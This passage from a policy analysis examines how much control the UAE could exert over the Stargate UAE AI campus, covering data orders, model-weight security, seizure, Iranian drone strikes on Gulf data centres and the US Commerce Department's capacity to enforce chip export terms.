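The Emirati side holds the lower layers. Khazna, which is building the site, is majority owned by G42 and runs 29 data centres in the UAE, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. The Trump administration's promise of "American-managed" cloud services, reported by The New Arab, concerns the upper layers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* calls OpenAI the site's "anchor tenant and co-operator". As a tenant, OpenAI can restrict access to its own space, but the Emirati side still owns the building.

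The Emirati state could almost certainly interrupt the campus, because the software runs on chips that need electricity, and whoever controls the power or the chips can stop the software. Reading or copying the data and models would be much harder, and the state's ability to do so depends on technical details that the companies haven't published.

### Which models the companies will keep there

Microsoft has given the clearest account of which AI models already run in the UAE. Microsoft (2025) wrote in November that it was using its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself. Some OpenAI and Anthropic weights were therefore presumably in Emirati data centres by then, at least while the models were running. Microsoft did not say which versions it was running or where it stores the weights when they are not in use.

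This takes few chips. The licences that Microsoft received in September 2025 allowed it to ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's much older A100 chips. If one GB300 does the work of seven or eight A100s, that is about 8,000 chips, which would draw 16 MW at 2 kW each. Model weights can therefore be at risk in a cluster far smaller than a gigawatt.

OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE suggests that the campus would serve finished models. OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE and described a site that could provide computing power to users within 2,000 miles, but did not mention training models or storing their weights. However, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reports that an unnamed American official indicated in May 2025 that the world's most powerful training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE.

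Training a model on the campus would expose more than serving one. A company that trains a model saves copies of the unfinished weights and needs its training data and code on site, all of which would help someone build a similar model. A long training run is also harder to move to another country than a chatbot's traffic.

### A legal order for data

Suppose a company in a neighbouring country rents computing power in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati security agency wants its files. The agency would first have to find out who holds them. Khazna might have only visitor logs, camera footage and electricity readings. If the company is a customer of Core42's cloud, Core42 has its account details, its payment records and probably its stored files.

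The agency would then order Core42 to hand them over. The order might never be put in writing, since Sheikh Tahnoon is both G42's chairman and the national security adviser. Core42 also agreed in September 2026 to develop a cloud with the UAE Cyber Security Council for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). The agreement is no sign of bad faith, since American cloud companies do similar work for Washington, but having the state as a customer would make it hard for Core42 to refuse it a favour.

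Encryption would help if the foreign company kept the key outside the UAE, because Core42 could then hand over only scrambled files. It would help less with data in use, because a model normally has to process a readable version of a question to answer it. An agency could therefore order the operator to record future questions instead of handing over stored ones.

An American operator offers better protection. OpenAI could keep its users' conversations in another country and give its Emirati staff no access to them. The agency would then need the cooperation of managers in San Francisco. It could still put pressure on local employees, and Microsoft alone has almost 1,000 full-time employees and related staff in the UAE. Chavez describes American companies abroad as operating between Washington's security rules and the host's claims to sovereignty, and the two are most likely to conflict over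 a request for data.

Contracts would offer little protection when the order came. Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers data protection and provides for arbitration in London, but a private contract does not normally override the criminal law of the country where the staff work. An arbitrator could award damages months later, but the agency would still have the information it had read.

This is probably the most likely way for the state to use the campus. It requires few resources, it may be legal under Emirati law, and the customer might never find out. The state could gain a lot, because the campus is supposed to serve governments and companies across the region. The UAE also has an ordinary interest in its own citizens' data. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes the first chip delivery as part of an effort to build "sovereign AI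 systems" inside the country.

### Secretly copying model weights

A state that copied the weights of a leading model could run it without OpenAI seeing what it asked, and could remove the safeguards that make the model refuse certain requests. The UAE would also have access to the hardware to run it, because its ministries and armed forces have been able to import advanced chips without a licence since July 2026, according to the rule in the Federal Register.

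Researchers expected this problem before the campus was announced. In late 2024, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that model weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if companies built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said one reason was that American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in another country. Both were mainly worried about theft by China, which could try to recruit a technician in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government knowing.

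The file itself is small. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a network would take:

- at 10 gigabits a second, 2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
- at a limit of 1 megabyte a second, 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

The second figure shows why Patel and colleagues want to limit how fast data can leave the storage that holds the weights. A transfer lasting three weeks gives the operator time to notice. The limit doesn't stop a technician from walking out with the drive, so the operator also has to encrypt the stored weights and keep the key elsewhere.

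The weights are hardest to protect while the model is running. Nvidia's recent chips support a method called confidential computing, which OpenAI could use as follows:

1. A server in Abu Dhabi starts up and sends OpenAI a signed report on its chips and basic software.
2. A computer in the United States checks the report. If everything matches, it sends the key to the encrypted weights.
3. The server decrypts the weights inside a protected area, which other programs and the data centre's administrators cannot read.
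4. If someone changes the basic software and restarts the server, the report no longer matches and OpenAI withholds the key.

Done properly, this would defeat an administrator who tried to copy the model or a technician who pulled out a server tray. It is weaker against an intelligence service with months of undisturbed access to the building. Such a service could tamper with servers before installation, attach equipment to the circuit boards, or stage a power failure to explain why a machine had gone offline. It could also pressure an OpenAI engineer whose family lived in Abu Dhabi.

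RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts defences into five levels, and only the highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The UAE may not be one of those states, but on its own territory it would have physical access that even a very skilled foreign hacker lacks.

American operators would reduce the risk most if they also did the manual work, so that no Emirati employee touched a rack holding weights. Microsoft's idea of a "vault within a vault" is a step toward this, but nobody has said whether Stargate UAE will have one. Just Security warned that the July rule might make weights harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

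The UAE has more opportunity than motive to steal OpenAI's models. Its ministries can already pay to use them, a stolen copy would be out of date within months, and discovery would put the whole campus at risk. The state would have more reason to steal a model for a purpose OpenAI would refuse to support, such as surveillance or weapons design. An employee who could sell a copy to China would also have more reason to steal one.

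### Seizing the site after a political break

If US–UAE relations collapsed, Emirati police could occupy the campus within hours. OpenAI would presumably cut the connection and revoke its encryption keys, which would make the stored weights and customer files unreadable. The weights in the chips' memory would remain until the machines lost power, so the occupiers would want to keep the power on. To protect those weights, OpenAI would need a system that automatically wiped a server's memory as soon as the server lost contact. It is not known whether OpenAI has planned one.

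The chips would still work after a seizure, since they have no known remote off switch. The stricter bill that Congressman Bill Foster plans for 2027 would require something close to one. The state could install new software and run freely available models, or Emirati ones such as Jais and K2 Think. It would get about 100,000 chips if it seized the completed first phase, and 500,000 if it waited for the full gigawatt.

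The Emirati state might not even need the police to break with its American partners. G42 reportedly owns the chips, so the break could take the form of G42 ending a lease. Just Security expected Washington to worry most if G42 owned the entire cluster and American companies only rented their share.

American export law might not prevent a handover either. The Ministry of Defense is an approved recipient, so G42 could apparently give it the servers without breaching the chip licence requirement, as long as no part 744 control applied. BIS could change the rule afterwards, but the ministry would already have the servers.

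If the UAE seized the campus, encryption and American operators would protect the models and the data, but the state would still have the hardware. Contracts might support a claim for compensation. The main deterrent is that a seizure would end the UAE's access to American chips and probably drive away every other foreign tenant. Just Security suggested that the Gulf states might try it if they concluded that the United States had broken its side of the deal, or if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it themselves. The second reason is more worrying because the United States could not remove it by keeping its side of the deal.

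How much the Emirati state could gain also depends on the campus's layout. The campus will probably become a network of sites across the UAE, according to the September 2026 Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post also carried. Spreading it out is meant to protect it from Iranian attack, but would also make it harder to use all the sites together to train a very large model.

### Using the threat of interruption

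The state can gain from its control of the campus's electricity without cutting the supply. If Washington were delaying an arms sale, for example, an Emirati official could mention to OpenAI that the grid will be tight this summer and that the campus may have to reduce its load. OpenAI's lobbyists would then have a reason to ask the White House to settle the dispute.

A warning that the campus might lose power during a heat wave would be hard to disprove, because the grid operator might really need to reduce supply to a site this large. Slow visas for engineers or a sudden safety inspection would be similarly hard to prove deliberate. Just Security adds that the Gulf states could freeze payments or return to Chinese suppliers.

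Neither encryption nor American staff could keep a data centre running if the state cut its power. Contracts could make G42 pay for lost service, but a cut ordered by the government might well count as an event beyond the company's control. The best protection is spare capacity elsewhere. Oracle is expected to make Stargate UAE part of its international cloud network, according to Invezz's *OpenAI and Nvidia back $100B Stargate AI project in UAE* (2025). That should make it easier to move work to other sites. If those sites had room, users would get slower answers, but the threat of a power cut would lose most of its force.

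Interruption would also hurt the owner. If the gigawatt costs $30 billion and must earn that back in five years, each idle day loses about $16 million, and G42 would bear much of that loss if it owns the cluster. The damage to the UAE's reputation could be worse. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

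For these reasons, a shutdown is unlikely, and hinting at one is more useful. The UAE can also exert the same influence more gently, through investment. Fattah and colleagues report that MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026 and that state-backed investors in the region are significant backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. An American company that depends on Abu Dhabi for both computing power and capital may go along with its wishes without being threatened.

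### What Washington could do in return

The simplest American response is to stop supplying chips. BIS could end G42's approval before April 2027 and withdraw approval from the Emirati ministries. It could do both quickly, because the statute that let it put the July rule into effect immediately would also let it reverse the rule immediately.

Withholding spare parts and software updates would take longer to work. If 3% of the chips failed each year and G42 could not repair them, 91% would still be running after three years. The existing software would also keep working, but it would gradually become easier to attack and less suited to new models.

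Washington's strongest means of pressure lie outside the AI deal. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and concluded a framework agreement on military cooperation and arms sales. The July rule also gave the Emirati armed forces easier access to American military items. A country under attack from Iran would be reluctant to risk this support. But Washington praised the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran in the same rule, so the United States would also lose something by withdrawing it.

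The matching investment gives Washington another way to pressure Abu Dhabi. If the UAE and its partners build the 5.7 GW of capacity they have committed to in the United States, Washington will have host control over those sites, as Abu Dhabi does over the campus. Freezing them would hurt American customers, but they are the closest the arrangement comes to each government holding assets that the other wants to protect.

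The balance shifts as the campus grows. A comparison with American capacity can start from Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If 70% go to American data centres, that would be about 4.1 million chips, or 8 GW at 2 kW each. Total American capacity is larger, because this estimate leaves out chips from earlier years and other makers.

| Installed in Abu Dhabi | Chips | Capacity still to come | Compared with 8 GW of new American capacity | Chips to replace each year, if they last four years |
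|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 100,000 | 4.8 GW | 2% | 25,000 |
| 1 GW | 500,000 | 4 GW | 12% | 125,000 |
| 5 GW | 2.5 million | None | 60% | 625,000 |

When the campus is running at 200 MW, Washington can still withhold 24 times the capacity the UAE already has, and American companies would hardly miss the site. At 1 GW the ratio falls to four, and losing the cluster could hurt a company with little spare capacity. Once all five gigawatts are running, Washington can withhold only replacement chips. Two years after a cut-off, the UAE would still have about 1.25 million working chips, more than twice as many as Stargate UAE is meant to hold.

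Growth would also help the United States. A five-gigawatt campus would need 625,000 new chips a year to stay the same size, which is more than the reported import quota. Cutting off the supply would therefore do the UAE more harm in the end, though the harm would take longer to appear. The American total will also have grown by then, so the 60% figure overstates how much the United States as a whole would depend on Abu Dhabi. The main danger is a short crisis late in the campus's growth, when the UAE could do a great deal with the chips it already had before the lack of new ones mattered.

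This is a reason to settle the terms of host control early. Chavez warns that without proper oversight, Washington has to rely on measures such as revoking licences, which are costly and come only after the damage is done.

### Would a "digital embassy" help?

A digital embassy, or data embassy, is a data centre whose contents remain under the law of a foreign state. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important government databases. A 2017 treaty protects the premises from entry and search, much like those of a diplomatic mission. In 2025, Just Security reported proposals to place data held in Gulf data centres under American jurisdiction in this way, but said it was unclear whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it.

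G42 has since launched a product with the same name. In a press release from Davos, G42 (2026) described Digital Embassies as agreements between governments that settle in advance whose law applies to data and systems. Core42 would provide the technical system, Greenshield, which controls access, data handling and audit records. A ministry from another country could then use computers in Abu Dhabi while that country's law governed the data.

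No published text gives the campus this status. G42 wrote only that the scheme "complements" the campus and could work with it, and the release named no government that had signed an agreement. Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure* reports that Emirati officials present Stargate UAE as a platform for other countries' data needs, so the idea may later be applied to the campus.

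G42's version is vulnerable to the host because Core42 would run the controls, and Core42 is the company the Emirati state could most easily order to bypass them. The version is also designed for governments' data and would not automatically cover OpenAI's weights.

A treaty between the United States and the UAE could do more by barring Emirati orders for data in a defined part of the campus, closing that part to Emirati officials, and letting American inspectors in. It would deal with legal orders quite well and would make covert copying a treaty violation. It would not guarantee the campus's electricity supply, because even a real embassy buys its power from the host country.

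The UAE's latest public commitment is much looser. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Stealing weights would clearly go against that aim, but a data order that was legal in the UAE might not. The declaration also probably creates no duty that a court could enforce.

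### Evidence that would settle the question

Whether the state could read customer data depends mostly on who can use the encryption keys. OpenAI, Oracle and Core42 could publish who holds the keys, in which country, and whether anyone in the UAE can use them without approval from abroad. If the law allows it, each company could also regularly publish how many Emirati orders for data it received and refused, which would show how the arrangement works in practice.

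A test would be more convincing than a policy as evidence that model weights are safe at the campus. OpenAI could load a worthless model of realistic size onto a few racks there, then give a team of specialists a month of physical access and a cooperative technician to help them extract the weights. If they succeeded, real weights would not be safe at the site. Failure would be only moderate evidence of safety, because an intelligence service has more time.

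To judge the threat of interruption, one would need the electricity agreement, which would show who can order a power cut and for what reasons, and OpenAI's spare capacity, which would show how much a cut would hurt. For seizure, it would be especially useful to know what happens to the chips under the contracts if the American tenants have to leave.

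## Iranian attacks and the physical protection of the campus

A seizure or a power cut would require a decision by Abu Dhabi, but Iran can damage the campus regardless. In 2026, Iran repeatedly attacked American companies' data centres in the Gulf. No public report describes a hit on the campus, but Iran has threatened it by name, and the UAE is reportedly changing the campus's design.

### The attacks from March to July 2026

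The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. An AWS data centre in Bahrain was also damaged that morning.

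Sources count these strikes differently. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that drones or missiles struck three data centres, while Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, mentions two. Amazon's statement of 2 March is the best guide. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that two sites in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near the one in Bahrain. The attack therefore damaged three sites but hit only two directly.

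The strikes disabled two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Cloud companies keep these zones physically separate so that a failure in one does not stop the others. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf lost service. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that firefighting caused further damage.

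More attacks followed in Bahrain. Egypt Independent reported a second disruption there in late March, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes a strike at the start of April, a day after the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs Iran's missile programme, had threatened American technology companies in the region. On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's media office denied this, but the denial is not conclusive. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities had repeatedly downplayed drone damage.

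On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened to do. The Guards had never before named a particular installation, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributes the video to Iran's armed forces, of which the Guards are part. Two Reuters sources confirmed that the map in the video showed the campus's correct location, a previously undisclosed site near Al Dhafra Air Base, The Straits Times reported. The base hosts American troops, and Iran attacked it during the war.

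A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), but it did not last. In July Iran attacked two sites in Bahrain that host Amazon equipment. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 24 July, ICT Business reported. The Guards claimed on 21 July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. European satellite images later showed damage at both sites but not how severe it was, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, so the claim of destruction is unconfirmed. Amazon's service records cannot confirm it either, because its Bahrain region was already down when the missiles hit, BTW Media noted.

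Iran damaged at least four data centres that Amazon used, two in each country. The total is five if the Bahraini site damaged in March was neither Askar nor Zallaq.

### Why this danger is different

The safeguards against diversion and remote access restrict what G42 and its customers may do with the chips. Encryption and American operators protect models and data from the host. None of these measures would stop a drone attack. Threatening to cut off chip supplies would serve no purpose either, because the UAE already wants to protect the campus as much as Washington does.

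A successful attack would also cause a different kind of loss, depriving OpenAI and G42 of computing power rather than giving China technology. The loss could last a long time, since Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months after the first strikes. Host control is a problem because American property in Abu Dhabi depends partly on Emirati decisions. The condition in the April video reverses this dependence, since the UAE could have lost its data centre because of an American decision about bombing Iran.

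An attack could still weaken the safeguards against diversion. After a fire, hundreds of chips might stop responding to location checks, and an inspector would have to search the wreckage to learn whether they had burned or disappeared. If G42 moved working servers to a safer site in a hurry, its records might become inaccurate.

Military use of the campus would make it a more likely target. RUSI explains that international law can permit an attack on a data centre that serves both civilian and military users, if the expected military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether the Amazon sites handled American or Israeli military work. The operators do not publish customer lists, so an attacker can allege a military use that outsiders cannot disprove.

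### The reported redesign

On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan for the campus. It cited six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site.

Three of the sources said the new design included interceptors against drones and missiles, along with electronic jamming equipment. One mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Two expected the first phase to go ahead at its present site with some added protection, and the rest to be spread over several locations. The same two said officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes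 would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 neither confirmed nor denied the Reuters report, saying that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI repeated that it was making good progress but did not address the redesign. Khazna was keeping to its fourth-quarter date for the first phase. About a week earlier, it had told Bloomberg that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, according to Fattah and colleagues. All three companies' statements are compatible with the Reuters report, because its sources also expected the first phase to continue.

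Later coverage has added little. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, wrote that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the plan, and Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, repeated the report three days later. Warner also reported that Dubai might build parts of its new airport underground, which makes a similar plan for the campus more believable. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. As of early December, no official confirmation or denial is known. There is also no satellite evidence, because Epoch AI's latest detailed image of the site predates the war.

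Dispersing computing across several sites protects well against a single hit but less well against an enemy that can reach the whole country. Amazon's UAE region was already divided into three separate zones, and Iran disabled two of them in one morning. Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of the region altogether.

### How much air defence can do

Soliman thinks that defending the Gulf's data centres is "eminently feasible". According to Soliman's figures, 253 of the 5,208 drones and 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran launched in the war up to 6 May hit something, so about 95% of the drones and 93% of the missiles failed.

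Those rates are less reassuring for one large and valuable target. Suppose Iran sent 20 drones at the campus and each had a 5% chance of getting through. The chance of at least one hit would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A dedicated defence could do better than the national average, but a large enough salvo could overwhelm it. Even one hit could disrupt the campus without destroying any chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline, Kahn reports. Building underground gives only partial protection, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it has to stay in the open air.

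Hardening the buildings is comparatively cheap. Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, told Bloomberg that measures such as perimeter walls and server protection add 5–7% to the cost of a data centre. That would be $1.5–2.1 billion for a $30 billion cluster. The estimate does not seem to include interceptors or tunnelling, which would probably cost much more.

### Harder to hit, harder to count

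If inspectors could pick racks at random from every site, their odds of finding a gap would be about the same as on a single campus. But each extra site requires travel and permission to enter, so they might visit only a few.

The table assumes sites of equal size, three inspections a year at different sites chosen at random, and a smuggler who removes chips from one site.

| Number of sites | Capacity of each | Share lost if Iran disables one | Chance that inspectors visit the site with missing chips |
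|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 GW | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 GW | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 500 MW | 10% | 30% |
| 25 | 200 MW | 4% | 12% |

Frequent transfers between sites would also make the chips harder to track, because a truck full of servers leaving one site may be going to another approved building. On a single campus, such a departure would need an explanation. Checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal is too imprecise to show reliably which Emirati site it was in.

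A full electronic check combined with surprise visits would still work if it covered every site within the same hour, since a chip cannot respond from two places at once. Dispersing the chips across ten sites would add little work for inspectors under such a system, but would otherwise make verification much harder than at a single site.

Secrecy may be the larger obstacle. A list of addresses would help Iran as well as inspectors, so the UAE now has a legitimate reason to restrict it. Data Center Map, a commercial directory, already withholds the coordinates in its *Stargate UAE* entry from the public because of the conflict. Outside researchers depend on satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes as an independent check on incomplete public listings. Researchers could not use these images to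 count halls inside a mountain, although power lines and cooling equipment would still indicate the rough capacity. The military sites would be the hardest for American inspectors to enter, and the Emirati armed forces can import advanced chips without a licence.

### Who would defend the campus, and who would pay

No published term of the partnership assigns responsibility for air defence, insurance or war losses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the campus deals with diversion and access to the technology, and neither it nor the Emirati notice of the framework is specific about attack. The unpublished texts may contain more, but they date from before the war.

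Without such a term, the UAE's armed forces are responsible for defending the campus, with whatever help American troops in the country give under separate military arrangements. According to Soliman, the Gulf states could either put dedicated air defences around each data centre cluster or protect data centres through the national system, as they do hospitals and power grids. He expects the national approach to be more expensive, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points. Spreading data centres across more sites narrows the cost difference, since 25 sites would need 25 sets of local defences. Soliman also wants defence agreements, with Washington or among the Gulf states, to give computing sites the same priority as energy facilities.

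RUSI also asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the owners would owe in return. The reported owner of Stargate UAE, however, is the Emirati company G42, which would probably bear most of the loss from an attack. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, and an analyst quoted by Reuters asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. If no insurer will cover the campus at a reasonable price, the Emirati state becomes its insurer in practice. OpenAI would lose the computing power, and its contract presumably determines whether it would still have to pay.

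### Two readings of the war

The attacks persuaded some analysts that the Gulf is a poor place for critical computing. On the second day of the Amazon outage, Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) described the damage to the region's image as a haven for computing. Winter-Levy called the attacks "a harbinger of what's to come", though he expects such attacks outside the Middle East too. The damage in July supports the pessimists, because it showed that Iran could hit the same targets again after months of war and a ceasefire. Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026) reported that several Gulf states were by then exchanging strikes with Iran and its allies.

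The National (2026), by contrast, reported in June that construction in the UAE showed no sign of slowing, and that the country had recommitted in March, during the war, to its $1.4 trillion investment in the United States. Soliman argues that the region's capital, cheap energy and location are unchanged, and that governments tend to invest more in a strategic industry when an enemy threatens it. He told The National that Ukraine doubled its data centre capacity while under Russian attack. The US–UAE alliance also deepened, with the US issuing its July 2026 export rule partly in recognition of the UAE's help against Iran. *US 'rewards' UAE with expanded AI access after role in war* (Press TV, 2026) shows that Iranian state media also saw this connection, which may make the campus a more attractive target.

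The second reading is right that the UAE is determined to build, but that does not make the campus safe. Soliman wrote in May, before the July strikes, and acknowledged that Iranian attacks on Gulf power plants would be a different order of risk. The danger also matters more for some uses than for others. For example, OpenAI could serve ChatGPT's users from abroad, but a ministry whose data must stay in the country could not move its work.

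The behaviour of companies that can choose where to build is a better guide to the risk than official statements, and that behaviour is mixed. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data centre operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were going ahead and others were waiting. Amazon, whose sites Iran had hit, announced up to 50 MW of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, a real commitment but only 1% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

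## Whether Washington will enforce the terms

The UAE is mainly responsible for defending the campus, but only Washington can punish a breach of the chip terms. To do so, it needs staff who can detect a breach and leaders willing to penalize a wartime partner and major investor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could probably check the chips on the campus with its current staff, but not all the cloud customers. Washington's willingness to punish a breach is harder to judge, partly because of the Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi.

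BIS can fine or prosecute G42 only if it breaks the law. It could do so if G42 gave servers to an unapproved company, or rented many chips to a Chinese company without the licence that the November rule requires. But if G42 switched off its voluntary monitoring, BIS could do little except withdraw G42's approval or let it lapse.

### Staff, money and the officer in Dubai

On 14 July 2026 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, put the enforcement unit at 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026. He asked for 669 positions and $301 million for 2027, and for 65 enforcement officials overseas instead of 25. Whether Congress has granted this is unconfirmed. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) put an enforcement officer's average workload at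 26 cases and 19 leads.

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the whole Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received $235 million for 2026. That is less than 1% of the reported cost of Stargate UAE. It is hard to tell how much more BIS needs, because GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it has no long-term workforce plan.

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. Export control officers carry out most of these visits. BIS's undated web page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officer posts, including one in Dubai that also handles Israel and Malta. Kessler's 25 overseas officials probably include other staff or officers in newer posts.

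The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and its export control officers made about 88% of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is roughly 1,620 checks, an average of 147 for each of the eleven officers. The report's main text gives no figure for the UAE, so outsiders cannot tell from it how closely BIS watches the country.

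These numbers are less of an obstacle to checking the campus than to checking the UAE's trading companies. Four visits a year to G42 would be less than 3% of one officer's checks, and BIS can still make them after the July rule because end-use checks can also cover goods that need no licence. The officer would need technical help to read serial numbers electronically, and auditing Core42's cloud customers would take far more work than the visits.

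A larger problem is that BIS normally notifies the foreign government or the company before a check, which gives an operator time to hide a gap. BIS also cannot force entry to a building in Abu Dhabi. According to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, BIS can put a company that blocks a check on the Unverified List, which warns exporters about companies BIS could not verify, or on the Entity List, its blacklist.

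### What happens after a bad check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) found that BIS did not always follow up on its checks. The audit covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Inspectors rated 38 checks unfavourable, meaning they saw signs of a violation, but BIS staff opened no investigative lead for seven of these. Inspectors could not complete another 94 checks. BIS left 15 of the companies in those cases off its internal watch list and took almost two years to add another.

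The main database lacked supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined. BIS staff chose whom to check by manually searching millions of shipping records, and the checks covered less than 1% of exported items.

BIS blamed some of these failures on the rush of new sanctions against Russia, and the audit did not examine chips or the UAE. BIS also would not have to find the right shipment if it were checking a single campus with a known address. But the follow-up failures could recur anywhere, because they happened after BIS had chosen a company and sent someone to check it.

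BIS has caught smaller offenders in the UAE. In April 2018, an export control officer learned that a company called WEBS was trying to send an American network switch from the UAE to Syria, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup*. During a first check, the accused trader denied selling to Syria. A month later, after another attempted shipment, the trader admitted that up to 80% of the company's sales went there.

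The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also still blacklists Emirati traders. It added two UAE entries to the Entity List in September 2025 and another in October (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). These cases show that BIS will act against minor companies in the UAE, but they are weak evidence of what it would do about G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

### The penalties available

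| Penalty | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher | Hard to collect from a company with few assets in the United States |
| Criminal charges | Prison for individuals, up to 20 years in the Super Micro case | The accused may be out of reach in the UAE |
| Refusal of a licence | Stops a particular shipment | Approved entities need few licences |
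| Loss of approved status | G42 would need licences for new chips | Leaves installed chips in place |
| Unverified List | More scrutiny of the company's orders | Does not ban all shipments |
| Entity List | New shipments need a licence despite G42's approval | Would disrupt American companies that work with G42 |

Adding G42 to the Entity List would override its approval because that list is in part 744 of the regulations, which still binds approved recipients. BIS could also amend the approved list. The July rule, as published in the Federal Register, sets out a procedure for adding names but none for removing them, and it does not specify what conduct would get a company removed.

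David Peters (2026), the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress in February that the maximum fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". If a company illegally transfers $100 million of servers and makes a $50 million profit, the maximum fine is $200 million. The transfer is therefore profitable on average if the chance of being fined is below 25% (50 ÷ 200). A company that expects BIS to be overworked might take that risk.

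BIS has nevertheless become much tougher on American companies. Kessler testified that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegal exports to a blacklisted company. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the exports, which implies that they were worth about $126 million.

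Enforcement is also slow. According to the inspector general's auditors, a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. AI chips last about as long, so G42 could have worn out a disputed server by the time BIS imposed a fine. Withholding the next shipment is quicker, which is one reason ending the licence requirement for G42 matters so much.

### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

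The conflict-of-interest charge concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family. It issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

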